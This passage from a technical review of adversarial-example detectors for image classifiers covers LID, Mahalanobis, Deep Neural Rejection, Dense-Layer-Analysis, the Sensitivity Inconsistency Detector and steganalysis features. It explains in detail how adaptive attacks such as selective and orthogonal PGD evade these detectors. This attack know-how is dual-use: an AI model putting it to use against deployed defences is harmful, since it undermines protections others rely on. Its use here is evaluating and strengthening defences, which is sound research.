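Ma and colleagues tested LID against five attacks. Against the strongest, Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, LID's AUROC was 0.992 on MNIST, 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and 0.976 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A detector that combined two older measures, the classifier's uncertainty and the density of clean images near the input, reached 0.954, 0.938 and 0.907 on the same datasets. LID did less well against the simple one-step attack on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.824.

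Lee and colleagues then ran both scores on deeper networks. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer ResNet. The last two columns are for a detector trained only on FGSM images.

| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | LID, trained on FGSM | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
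| Carlini and Wagner | 0.822 | 0.958 | 0.775 | 0.939 |

The Mahalanobis score did best in most comparisons, though LID was slightly ahead against DeepFool on a different network (0.851 to 0.834). The Mahalanobis score also usually transferred better to attacks not used in training. On SVHN, however, its AUROC against DeepFool fell from 0.957 to 0.722 when the training set contained only FGSM images.

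LID's AUROC against the Carlini and Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 was 0.989 in the paper that introduced the method and 0.822 in Lee and colleagues' tests. The networks were different, and Lee and colleagues were running a competitor's method, so it's hard to know what caused the drop. A static AUROC is specific to a network and attack set-up, and may not hold for another.

After training on one-step attacks, the older uncertainty measure had an AUROC of 0.027 against an iterative attack on CIFAR-10, so it almost always ranked adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones. Ma and colleagues attributed this to the attack's fixed 50 steps, which pushed images well past the boundary between classes and made the classifier even more certain about them than about clean images. LID could still detect those images, but an attack that aimed for high confidence later fooled it.

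### Reading the distances as a sequence

The Mahalanobis score keeps only the nearest class at each layer, and LID ignores classes altogether. In 2018, Carrara and colleagues instead computed the mean activation of every class at every layer and recorded an input's distance to each mean, as the *Btech thesis report on adversarial attack detection and purification* (2022) describes. With ten classes, each layer gives ten distances, which indicate which classes the image resembles at that depth.

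An image's distances from the class means, taken layer by layer, form a path. A clean photograph of a cat might start at similar distances from all the class means and move steadily towards "cat". An adversarial copy that the network labels "dog" might start along the same path and turn towards "dog" near the end. The path as a whole can be unusual even if the image is not unusual at any one layer.

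The detector judges the path with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. It takes in the distances layer by layer and outputs the probability of an attack. The thesis reports that the LSTM did better than an ordinary network given all the distances at once, which fits the idea that their order carries information.

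*Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) applies the same design to a face-recognition network with 16 blocks and 500 identities. Each face becomes 16 × 500 = 8,000 distances. The paper tries both the mean and the medoid (the most central actual member) as the representative of each class. The number of distances grows with the number of classes, so the method would become unwieldy for a system that recognises millions of people.

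### Deep Neural Rejection

All of the detectors above need adversarial images to train their final step. Sotgiu and colleagues wanted to avoid that, an aim that the later contrastive auxiliary networks share. Their system, Deep Neural Rejection (DNR), uses support vector machines (SVMs) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. Such an SVM compares the input's features z with stored training examples z_i through

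$$K(z, z_i) = \exp\left(-\gamma\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2\right)$$

and adds up the results with learned weights. With γ = 1, a stored example at distance 1 contributes 0.37 of its weight, one at distance 2 contributes 0.018, and one at distance 3 about 0.0001. An input far from all the stored examples therefore gets almost no support for any class, and the system can reject it for that reason. DNR works as follows.

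1. The designer picks several layers. Sotgiu and colleagues used three, all from the later part of the network.
2. At each layer, an SVM learns to classify clean images from the features there and gives one confidence score per class.
3. A further SVM, the combiner, takes the 30 scores (three layers, ten classes) and outputs a final score for each class. It learns from images that the layer SVMs did not see in training, so that it doesn't rely on overconfident scores.
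4. If the highest final score is no greater than a threshold θ, the system rejects the image. Otherwise it returns the class with that score.

Sotgiu and colleagues set θ to reject 10% of clean images, a high rate compared with the 1% at which Carlini and Wagner advise reporting detection.

They also attacked the system with full knowledge of it. Their attack minimised

$$\Omega(x') = s_y(x') - \max_{j\notin\{0,y\}} s_j(x')$$

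within an L2 budget, where y is the correct class and 0 stands for rejection. The attacker lowers the correct class's score and raises the best competitor's, and leaves rejection out of the competition because a rejected image is a failure.

As the attack was allowed to alter images more, the rejection rate first rose, because slightly altered images landed in empty regions between the classes. It then fell as the images moved in among clean images of another class. DNR lost accuracy more slowly than the unprotected network and did slightly better than Neural Rejection, an earlier version by Melis and colleagues that used only the last layer.

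### FADER and a common scheme

Each stored example adds to the running time because the system compares every input with it. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) replaced the SVMs with RBF networks, which use the same kernel but a fixed number of reference points. Training can move these points and adjust the width of each kernel, whereas an SVM's reference points must be training images, and the training procedure determines how many are kept.

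On CIFAR-10, the original DNR stored 25,555 reference points across its four SVMs, while the FADER version stored 1,000 in total. Crecchi and colleagues say this reduction did not reduce performance. The two versions had similar accuracy under attack, but accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 89.2%. On MNIST, FADER used 560 reference points instead of 14,567, and clean accuracy rose from 96.1% to 98.9%.

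Crecchi and colleagues also set out a general scheme that covers most detectors of this kind. A layer detector φ turns the features at one layer into scores, a combiner σ joins the scores from all layers, and a final rule either accepts the predicted class or rejects the input. In Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, for example, φ finds the closest training images at each layer and σ is a statistical test. Crecchi and colleagues included DNR in their comparison but left out the three detectors described before it, although those fit the scheme equally well.

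| System | Layer detector φ | Scores per layer | Combiner σ | Adversarial images in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Spread of distances to the k nearest clean images | 1 | Logistic regression | Yes |
| Mahalanobis | Scaled distance to the nearest class mean | 1 | Logistic regression | Yes |
| Distance sequences | Distance to every class mean | One per class | LSTM | Yes |
| DNR | RBF SVM | One per class | RBF SVM | No |
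| DNR with FADER | RBF network | One per class | RBF network | No |

A combiner that receives one score per class from each layer can detect when an input best matches different classes at two layers. Logistic regression on a single score per layer can't detect this disagreement, because those scores don't identify the class.

### How an attack on LID failed, and how another succeeded

Ma and colleagues stressed that they meant LID as a way to study adversarial images, not as a finished defence, but they did run an adaptive test. They added a penalty for high LID, computed at the layer just before the final probabilities, to Carlini and Wagner's attack and tried it on 1,000 clean images per dataset. The attack failed every time against the detector that used all layers. They concluded that including LID in the attacker's goal did not make detection any harder.

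*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) drew the opposite conclusion from the same result. The attack could change the image without limit, so in principle it could turn a picture of a cat into a real picture of a dog, which the detector would have to accept. If such an attack succeeds less than 100% of the time, its search has got stuck, and the success rate isn't evidence that the detector is robust.

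They traced the problem to the nearest neighbours. The gradient of the LID score gives the best direction for the k images currently nearest to the input. Once the input moves, other images become the nearest, and the direction is wrong for them. This is a kind of gradient masking, even though the LID formula is easy to differentiate.

Their own attack ignored LID and targeted only the classifier. They optimized for images that the classifier would misclassify with high confidence, whereas the usual version of the attack stops soon after the label changes. With a perturbation limit of 0.015, about half the common 8/255, this cut the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as clean, nearly the same as the 98% it passed of clean images.

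This is a worse failure than losing to an informed attacker, because the attack was static. LID had learned to recognise images that only just cross the boundary between classes, and its high scores may have come from that rather than from any property adversarial images share. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, reached a similar conclusion in separate experiments that varied the attack's confidence. They also found LID ineffective against images made on a different network, as an attacker without access to the system would have to do.

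Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score against four standard attacks on the classifier, so the AUROC figures don't measure how well it detects images from an attacker who knows about the detector. There is reason to expect it to do worse against such an attacker, because the score involves no search for neighbours and the defender's own pre-processing step already computes its gradient with respect to the image. The attacker could use the same gradient to make an adversarial image look normal, taking many steps instead of the defender's single step.

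### The re-evaluation of Deep Neural Rejection

DNR had a better adaptive test than LID, but the test still overestimated the defence's robustness. DNR's designers created an attack specifically for this defence and tried several step sizes at each update. They also argued, much as Athalye and colleagues had, that accuracy must fall to zero once the allowed perturbation is large enough.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, built automatic checks for attacks that fail because of their own flaws rather than the strength of the defense, and tested them on systems including DNR. One check tests whether the attacker's loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps, which would mean the attack stopped too early. Another removes the limit on perturbation size, so if the attack still fails, its search must have got stuck.

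They first repeated the original style of attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 50 steps. DNR kept a robust accuracy of 75%. Both checks flagged problems with the attack. It had not converged on any of the images, and it still failed on all ten images they tried with unlimited perturbation size.

The cause is the kernel that makes rejection possible. Far from the stored examples, every class score is almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero. The original attack moved in proportion to the gradient, so it barely moved once it reached such a region. Standard PGD steps by the gradient's sign and doesn't slow down there. After Pintor and colleagues corrected the steps, ran the attack for longer and changed how its loss treated the rejection class, robust accuracy fell to 3%.

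AutoPGD, an off-the-shelf version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, did just as well, bringing DNR down to 2% with an ordinary loss. With a different loss, it brought DNR down only to 20%, because that loss divides by a difference between class scores, and the scores were nearly equal. Testing with only the second loss would have made DNR look ten times as robust as it was.

Four of the seven people who wrote this paper had also designed DNR, so the result partly corrects their own work, which makes it more credible. Crecchi and colleagues had already encountered the problem while attacking DNR for the *FADER* paper, when the search kept getting stuck in the rejection regions. They worked around it by computing gradients on a copy of the system with a smaller γ, which widens the kernels and gives the attack a slope to follow.

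### One layer or several

The evidence for using several layers comes from comparisons that each group ran on its own system, and these comparisons are weaker than they first appear.

For LID, Ma and colleagues measured how well each layer's score separated attacks from clean images on CIFAR-10. The convolutional layers contributed little. Scores became useful only in the fully connected layers near the end, and were best at the final probabilities. In the adaptive test, the detector that used one layer stopped 95.7% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on SVHN, and the one that used all layers stopped 100% on both. This difference of a few points can't be attributed to the extra layers, because the attack didn't work properly. The attack also penalised LID at only one layer, so it wasn't designed to evade detection at the others.

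Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that earlier layers often did better than the last one with their score, including against DeepFool. Which layers are useful therefore depends on the score as well as on the attack and the network. Their full breakdown of what each component adds used photographs of house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which are unfamiliar images, not attacks. It reports the detection rate at a false positive rate of 5%.

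| Version of the Mahalanobis detector | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| Last layer, with pre-processing | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| All layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| All layers, with pre-processing | 96.4% | 0.991 |

Using all the layers instead of one raised the detection rate by 37 percentage points. The pre-processing step raised it by about as much with the last layer alone, and with that step in place, the extra layers added only four points. The designers could also get much of the earlier layers' information from the last layer by probing it differently.

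On CIFAR-10, at L2 budgets between 0.1 and 1, DNR was more accurate than its single-layer version, even though the single-layer version rejected more of the adversarial images. DNR more often gave the correct label to the images it let through, so the extra layers helped it more as a classifier than as a detector. They also raised the number of stored reference points from 5,257 to 25,555. DNR's lead was small and may not hold under a better attack, because the comparison used one that Pintor and colleagues later found to be faulty.

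## Dense-Layer-Analysis and the attack that defeated it

The distance-based detectors reduce each layer to a few scores and then join the scores. Dense-Layer-Analysis (DLA), which Sperl and colleagues published in 2019, instead joins the raw activations of several layers into one long vector and trains a neural network to label that vector clean or adversarial. In its designers' adaptive test on CIFAR-10, evading DLA seemed to require large changes to the image, but two years later Bryniarski and colleagues evaded it with small changes.

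### One vector from the dense layers

In a dense layer, also called a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Image classifiers usually end with one or more dense layers, after the convolutional layers. The idea of monitoring them came from software testing. Engineers who test neural networks measure "neuron coverage", roughly how much of the network a set of inputs activates, much as programmers measure how many lines of code a test runs. Sperl and colleagues guessed that adversarial images activate the dense layers in a distinctive pattern.

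They build the detector as follows.

1. Make adversarial copies of the training images with one attack method, spread over all the wrong classes.
2. Run the clean and adversarial images through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations of every dense layer as one vector per image.
3. Train an "alarm" network on these vectors. It has six dense layers: five hidden ones with 112, 100, 300, 200 and 77 units, and an output layer with two.
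4. Repeat the procedure for each attack method, which gives one alarm network per attack.

Every alarm network receives the vector of each new input, and the system refers suspicious inputs to a human expert. The owner decides whether a referral requires one alarm, a majority or all of them. This choice greatly affects the number of false alarms. If five alarm networks each flagged 20% of clean images and their errors were independent, a system that acted on any single alarm would flag 67% of clean images. The true figure would be lower because the networks all receive the same vector, so their errors would overlap.

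DLA combines features from different layers but not from different scales. A dense layer has no spatial grid, so its activations don't record where in the image something odd occurs, and there are no coarse and fine maps to merge. The layers DLA uses are also close together. One of the two CIFAR-10 classifiers in the tests had four convolutional layers and a single hidden dense layer of 512 units, so DLA used activations only from the very end of that network. Ma and colleagues had already found their LID scores most useful in the last layers, which gave some precedent for this choice.

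### Detection of static attacks

Sperl and colleagues report most results as F1 scores, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision (the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial). The score runs from 0 to 1, but a detector that flags every input scores 0.67 on a test set that is half clean and half adversarial. The table shows each alarm network's results against the attack it was trained on and, for CIFAR-10, the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

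| Attack | MNIST, F1 | CIFAR-10, plain convolutional network, F1 | Clean images flagged | CIFAR-10, ResNet, F1 | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.988 | 0.847 | 19% | 0.815 | 24% |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.990 | 0.852 | 16% | 0.832 | 24% |
| PGD | 0.991 | 0.843 | 17% | 0.833 | 22% |
| DeepFool | 0.981 | 0.855 | 16% | 0.833 | 25% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.977 | 0.733 | 24% | 0.727 | 37% |

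The results are very good on MNIST (here for LeNet, a small convolutional network) but not on CIFAR-10, even though each alarm network was tested on the same attack it was trained on. Averaged over both CIFAR-10 classifiers, the alarm networks missed 16% of attacks and flagged 22% of clean images. Sperl and colleagues saw the tilt towards false alarms as a reason to use DLA where security matters most, but a system that sends about one in five legitimate images to a human expert would be expensive to run.

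They also trained a combined alarm network on all the attacks at once and judged it superior, but it scored lower than the specialised networks in 19 of 20 comparisons on individual attacks. Its best-looking CIFAR-10 result, an F1 score of 0.932, came from a test set that pooled the images from all the attacks, so most of the set was adversarial. With five adversarial images to every clean one, a detector that flags everything would score 0.91. Against FGSM alone, the same network had an accuracy of 70.8% and an F1 score of 0.771. If half of those test images were adversarial, these scores imply that it caught about 98% of attacks and flagged about 57% of clean images.

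### Attacks not seen in training

To simulate a new attack, Sperl and colleagues tested each alarm network on images from attacks it had not been trained on. On the plain CIFAR-10 network, the alarms trained on FGSM, iterative FGSM, PGD and DeepFool detected one another's attacks with 84–85% accuracy. Against the Carlini and Wagner attack, the same four alarms were only 57–59% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. The alarm trained on Carlini and Wagner images was 66–70% accurate on the other four attacks.

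Transfer was better on MNIST, though just as lopsided. On LeNet, the alarm trained on Carlini and Wagner images was at least 94% accurate against every other attack, while the alarm trained on PGD images was 72% accurate against Carlini and Wagner images. Sperl and colleagues concluded that DLA would most likely catch future attacks as well. The CIFAR-10 figures support only the narrower claim that it would catch a future attack resembling one in the training set.

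Two controls are more encouraging about the basic idea. To test whether the alarm network had only learned to recognise noise, the researchers added random noise to clean images, matched in size to the adversarial changes. For FGSM on LeNet, the F1 score fell moderately, from 0.988 to 0.896. They also tried to train an alarm to recognise the classifier's ordinary mistakes on unaltered images, and failed. So the patterns in the dense layers seem to come from the attacks and not from misclassification in general. This supports the weak version of the multi-layer hypothesis, in which attacks leave traces in the monitored layers if the attacker ignores those layers.

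### The designers' own adaptive attack

Sperl and colleagues then attacked the classifier and alarm network together, using Carlini and Wagner's combined loss, which treats "detected" as one more class. On MNIST the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and the mean L2 distance between original and adversarial images rose by 62%. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 84.1% of the time, and the mean distance rose from 0.14 to 5.06, a factor of 36. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over the image, a distance of 5.06 changes each value by about 23/255, nearly three times the common limit of 8/255.

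This result could mean that DLA is robust on CIFAR-10 or that the attack was poor, and there are two reasons to suspect the attack. First, its loss doesn't limit how much the image may change, so by the argument that Athalye and colleagues made about LID, a success rate under 100% means that the search got stuck. Second, DLA's designers ran the attack for up to 3,000 iterations on MNIST, with 20 rounds of search for the constant that balances distortion against success, but for only 100 iterations and five rounds on CIFAR-10. So DLA looked strongest on the dataset where the attack ran for far fewer steps and where DLA's static results were much weaker.

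### Why a weighted sum wastes the budget

A different kind of attack defeated Dense-Layer-Analysis. The traditional attack minimises L + λg, where L is the classifier's loss on the target label, g is the detector's score and λ is a weight. Bryniarski and colleagues define g so that an image passes when g is below zero. Images that score −0.1 and −3 both pass, but the lower score still reduces the sum.

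Suppose λ is 2, the image already passes the detector, and the classifier still returns the correct label. A small change to some pixels would lower g by 0.6 and raise L by 1. The sum changes by 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, so the search makes the change. This moves the image further from the target label, and lowering g doesn't help because the image already passed the detector. Each pixel can move only as far as ε, so pixels pushed to their limits to lower g can't be pushed further to fool the classifier.

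With λ = 1, the same change would raise the sum by 0.4, so the search would avoid it. But that λ may be too small later, when the image has the target label but the detector flags it. Because the loss surfaces of deep networks are not convex, there may be no single λ that works for the whole search.

### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues do away with λ by working on one goal at a time. Write a for the gradient of the classifier's loss on the target label and b for the gradient of the detector's score, both taken with respect to the image. The selective attack moves the image against the direction

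$$d = \begin{cases} a & \text{if the image does not yet have the target label} \\ b & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

and then clips the result to the perturbation budget as usual. While the label is wrong for the attacker's purpose, the attack ignores the detector. Once the classifier returns the target label, the attack works only on the detector, and it switches back if the label is lost. Because it never adds the two gradients together, it makes no difference if one is a hundred times larger than the other.

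The weakness of this scheme is that a and b often point in nearly opposite directions. A step that helps against the classifier then undoes the previous step against the detector, and the search can go back and forth without getting anywhere. The orthogonal attack, which gives Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent its name, removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal:

$$d = \begin{cases} a - \dfrac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b & \text{if the image does not yet have the target label} \\[2ex] b - \dfrac{a\cdot b}{a\cdot a}\,a & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

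The paper's projection notation is ambiguous, so this version follows the paper's stated aim of stepping at right angles to the gradient of the goal not being pursued.

A two-pixel example shows the effect. Let a = (2, 1) be the gradient of the classifier's loss, and let b = (−1, 1). For small steps, the change in a quantity is the dot product of its gradient with the step. A plain descent step is −a = (−2, −1).

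- The classifier's loss changes by 2 × (−2) + 1 × (−1) = −5.
- The detector's score changes by (−1) × (−2) + 1 × (−1) = +1, so the image becomes more suspicious.

For the orthogonal step, a·b = −2 + 1 = −1 and b·b = 2, so the direction is (2, 1) + ½(−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5), and the step is (−1.5, −1.5).

- The classifier's loss changes by 2 × (−1.5) + 1 × (−1.5) = −4.5.
- The detector's score changes by 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.

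The attack keeps 4.5 of the 5 units of progress without changing the detector's score. Once the image has the target label, the attack lowers the detector's score instead. A plain step would lower that score by 2 but raise the classifier's loss by 1, so the attack uses a projected step, which lowers the score by 1.8 and leaves the loss unchanged.

The projection is exact only for very small steps, since the gradients change as the image changes. It also shortens the step more when the gradients conflict more directly. If they are exactly opposed, the projected step is zero and the orthogonal attack stops, while the selective attack can still move toward one objective and correct any harm to the other later.

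### The result against Dense-Layer-Analysis

Bryniarski and colleagues obtained the source code and trained models from DLA's designers and ran both attacks on CIFAR-10. Every attack targeted a wrong label chosen at random. The table gives SR@5 and SR@50, the success rates at false positive rates of 5% and 50%.

| Attack on DLA | SR@5, ε = 0.01 | SR@50, ε = 0.01 | SR@5, ε = 0.031 | SR@50, ε = 0.031 |
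|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | at most 13% | – | – | – |
| Orthogonal | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |
| Selective | 83% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |

At the common budget of 8/255 (0.031), both attacks succeeded every time at a false positive rate of 5%. Even at a false positive rate of 50%, where the defender rejects half of all clean images, the selective attack succeeded 86.5% of the time. DLA's designers checked the adversarial images and confirmed the result.

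The 13% for the original evaluation comes from Bryniarski and colleagues, who do not explain how they got it. It is not directly comparable with the 84.1% that DLA's designers reported for their own attack, because that attack could change the image without limit and this one could not. The distances are easier to compare. If no value changes by more than 0.01, a CIFAR-10 image can move by an L2 distance of at most 0.55, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The designers' attack moved images by 5.06 on average, about nine times as much. That distance was therefore due far more to the search they ran than to any difficulty in evading the detector.

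The 83% figure is for the selective attack. The orthogonal attack, though more elaborate, did less than half as well at the small budget. Bryniarski and colleagues give no reason, but the two gradients may conflict strongly on DLA, so that the projection leaves little of each step. A tester who had run only the orthogonal attack at ε = 0.01 would have badly overestimated DLA's robustness. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack to new defences without adapting it. In the abstract of the version presented at ICLR 2022, they name Selective Projected Gradient Descent as a method in its own right.

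### The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector

The same attacks also defeated a detector that compares two networks, whereas DLA uses several layers of one. Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed this detector in *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*. They started from the conjecture that adversarial images tend to lie close to strongly curved parts of the boundaries between classes, and clean images further away. If so, shifting a boundary slightly should change the classifier's answer on many adversarial images but few clean ones.

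To shift the boundary, they trained a second classifier, called the dual, with the same structure as the first but with a wavelet layer in front. A wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse version and the fine detail missing from it, and the layer computes a weighted sum of such components. The dual therefore learns the same task from a version of the image with a different balance between scales.

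The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) runs each image through both networks and subtracts the twin's output from the original's, class by class:

$$S(x) = \left\{f_i(x) - g_i(x)\right\}_{i=1}^{K}$$

Here f_i and g_i are the two networks' outputs for class i, and K is the number of classes. Suppose that for a clean photograph, the original outputs 0.90 for "cat" and the twin outputs 0.88, a difference of 0.02. For an adversarial copy, the original might output 0.80 for "dog" and the twin 0.30, a difference of 0.50. A detector trained on these differences decides whether to reject the image. This method combines information by comparing outputs from two treatments of scale instead of two depths.

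Tian and colleagues point out that attackers usually design adversarial images in a single domain, mostly the pixel domain. An attacker who knows about SID has no reason to keep to one domain, since the wavelet layer and the twin also have gradients. They tested such an attacker, using a loss that was a weighted sum of the two goals.

Bryniarski and colleagues give 0.95 as the lowest AUROC that SID's designers reported against any single attack. They again used the designers' code and trained models for their own test. At ε = 0.01, the orthogonal attack reached an SR@5 of 93.1% and the selective attack 91.1%, compared with the maximum of 9% they give for the original evaluation. At ε = 0.031, both reached 100%. Against SID, the orthogonal attack did better. At ε = 0.01, its lead was larger at a false positive rate of 50%, where it succeeded 76.6% of the time and the selective attack 49.1%.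 Neither variant can replace the other, so a tester needs to run both.

DLA and SID therefore failed in much the same way, although the designers of both had tried an informed attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) had already got past thirteen published defences whose designers had also attempted adaptive tests. A successful attack on SID has to make both networks give similar outputs for the same wrong label. The 100% success rate at the common budget shows that such images exist within 8/255 of ordinary photographs, so treating scale differently did not by itself keep the twin network from making the same mistake.

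## Detectors that fuse network features with image-noise features

Dense-Layer-Analysis and the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector both classify an image by what neural networks compute from it. Other detectors use the image's noise, the fine variation that remains after a filter removes most of the picture's content, either alone or fused with features from a neural network. Fusing the two should make evasion harder if an attacker can't easily make both look normal at once.

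### Perturbations as hidden messages

Steganography hides a message in an ordinary file, for example by raising or lowering some of an image's pixel values by one. Steganalysis detects such messages by looking for disturbances in the close relations between neighbouring pixels in a photograph. Adversarial perturbations also consist of small changes that disturb these relations, so *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed borrowing methods from steganalysis. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed the idea into a detector with two alternative sets of features in *Detection Based Defense Against Adversarial Examples From the Steganalysis Point of View*.

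The simpler set is called SPAM, short for subtractive pixel adjacency matrix. An attacker might change each value by one in a row of five pixels from a smooth part of a photograph.

| | Pixel values | Differences (each value minus the next) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 100, 101, 101, 102 | 0, −1, 0, −1 |
| Altered | 101, 99, 102, 100, 103 | 2, −3, 2, −3 |

Nobody would see the change, but the differences now swing back and forth in a way that is unusual for a smooth area. SPAM measures this by recording how often each difference follows the two before it:

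$$M_{x,y,z} = P\left(A_{j+2}=x \mid A_{j+1}=y,\; A_j=z\right)$$

Here A_j is the j-th difference in the row. The detector uses only differences from −3 to 3, so each difference has seven possible values and there are 7³ = 343 probabilities. It repeats the calculation in eight directions, then averages the four horizontal and vertical results and, separately, the four diagonal ones. This gives 2 × 343 = 686 features, which contain almost no information about what the picture shows.

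The method needs large images. To estimate 343 probabilities, it can use 49,504 runs of three differences in each horizontal direction from one colour channel of a 224-pixel square image, but only 928 from one channel of a CIFAR-10 image. Liu and colleagues say their detectors do not work very well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the images are too small, so they tested on ImageNet.

### Richer features and a map of likely changes

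The larger set, the Spatial Rich Model (SRM), uses 45 rules to estimate each pixel from its neighbours and records the errors. It then rounds the errors and counts how often each combination of four neighbouring errors occurs, which gives 34,671 features.

Neither set uses the protected classifier, but Liu and colleagues also built enhanced versions that do. An attacker is more likely to change pixels that strongly affect the classifier's loss. To find these pixels for gradient-sign attacks, the defender picks 100 target classes at random, computes the gradient of the loss for each, scales its absolute values to between 0 and 1, and averages the 100 resulting maps. The enhanced features give more weight to pixels with high values on the averaged map. In the SRM version, each group of four errors adds the highest of its four map values to the count, instead of adding 1.

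The final decision comes from an ensemble of Fisher linear discriminants, which are linear rules that each use a random selection of the features. Liu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack and tested it on 10,000 ImageNet images and their adversarial copies, generated using a VGG-16 network. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that each version detected and, for the hardest attack, the percentage of clean images that it wrongly flagged.

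| Features | FGSM, 2/255 | Iterative FGSM, 2/255 | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | Clean images flagged (Carlini and Wagner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 94 | 94 | 85 | 68 | 30 |
| SPAM, enhanced | 97 | 96 | 86 | 83 | 20 |
| SRM | 98 | 97 | 95 | 91 | 12 |
| SRM, enhanced | 98 | 97 | 95 | 93 | 8 |

The map helped most against the Carlini and Wagner attack, which makes very small changes and was the hardest to detect with the plain features alone. All of these attacks targeted only the classifier, and each detector was tested on the same attack it was trained on.

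### The attack on the simpler features

In their 2018 preprint, Liu and colleagues wrote that an attacker could not directly mount a second-round attack on their detector, because it uses handcrafted features and linear rules instead of a neural network. They left the design of such an attack as an open problem. In the abstract of the 2019 version, they claimed only that such an attack is hard.

Bryniarski and colleagues tackled the problem by applying the orthogonal attack, which they also used against Dense-Layer-Analysis. The attack needs a gradient, but SPAM masks the gradient by rounding each difference into a bin before counting.

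They replaced the count with an approximation that varies smoothly within each bin. It adds up the actual differences in a bin and divides the sum by the bin's value. Differences of 2.0 and 2.4 both fall into bin 2, where they now count as 4.4/2 = 2.2 instead of 2, so the total changes when a pixel moves slightly. (The formula as printed would divide by zero for bin 0, so their code presumably treats that bin separately.)

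When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and detector, the attack reached an SR@5 of 98.8% on ImageNet at ε = 0.01 (about 2.5/255) and 100% at ε = 8/255. Bryniarski and colleagues report that the best attack by the detector's designers had succeeded less than 3% of the time.

At a false positive rate of 50%, the attack succeeded only 54% of the time at the smaller budget. This is roughly what one would expect if the detector couldn't tell adversarial images from clean ones, because it would then flag about half of each. The AUROC was almost exactly 0.5, which supports this reading.

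However, Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a modified version of the detector. They had only MATLAB code that was awkward to use, so they rebuilt the detector with a three-layer neural network in place of the linear ensemble. They also describe SPAM as using pairs of differences, where Liu and colleagues used runs of three, which would give 98 features instead of 686. An attacker could craft images against the neural network and hope that they also evade the ensemble, but an SR@5 measured on the network doesn't establish how often they would.

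They left SRM out because they saw only a marginal benefit over SPAM. That is roughly true for FGSM, but against the Carlini and Wagner attack, SRM caught 91% of the images and SPAM caught 68%. The attack disproves the idea that handcrafted features are safe because they lack a usable gradient, but the strongest version of the detector still needs its own adaptive test.

### Handcrafted and learned features in one vector

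Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Fusion Based Adversarial Example Detection Against Second-Round Adversarial Attacks*, designed a fusion detector to resist attackers who target the classifier and detector together. They kept the handcrafted features of the steganalysis detector, which two of them had worked on, to defend against such attackers. But they noted that these features detect sparse perturbations, which change only a few pixels, poorly.

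SPAM has this weakness because it estimates probabilities from counts over the whole image. If an attacker changes 20 pixels in a 224×224-pixel image, at most 80 of the 49,504 runs in a horizontal direction change, so the estimated probabilities barely change. Deep features, which a neural network learns from data, can respond to a few pixels that strongly affect the classification.

Qin and colleagues compress the handcrafted features before fusing them with the deep ones, in a step they call expansion-then-reduction. Without this step, the 34,671 handcrafted features could easily outweigh the deep ones. If there were 512 deep features, for example, they would make up only 1.5% of the combined vector.

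Qin and colleagues report an average accuracy of more than 95% over various types of perturbation and a success rate of about 10% for adaptive attacks. The abstract and impact statement don't specify the dataset, the perturbation budget or what the attacker knew, so the 10% can't be compared directly with the 98.8% for the attack on SPAM. Gradients pass easily through the deep features but not through the counting used to compute the handcrafted ones, so an attack that doesn't approximate the counting would target only the deep features. Its failure would be weak evidence that the detector is robust.

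### A colour stream and a noise stream

In *Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2021) wanted a detector that could protect any classifier without access to its internals. They observed that attacks increase an image's total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ. On CIFAR-10, the average total variation was 342 for clean images and 424 after a PGD attack.

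The detector has two small convolutional networks with the same structure but separate weights. One, the colour stream, takes the image itself. The other, the noise stream, takes the output of three fixed SRM filters, which remove most of the image's content and leave the local noise. Both sets of features come from these networks, not from the classifier the detector protects.

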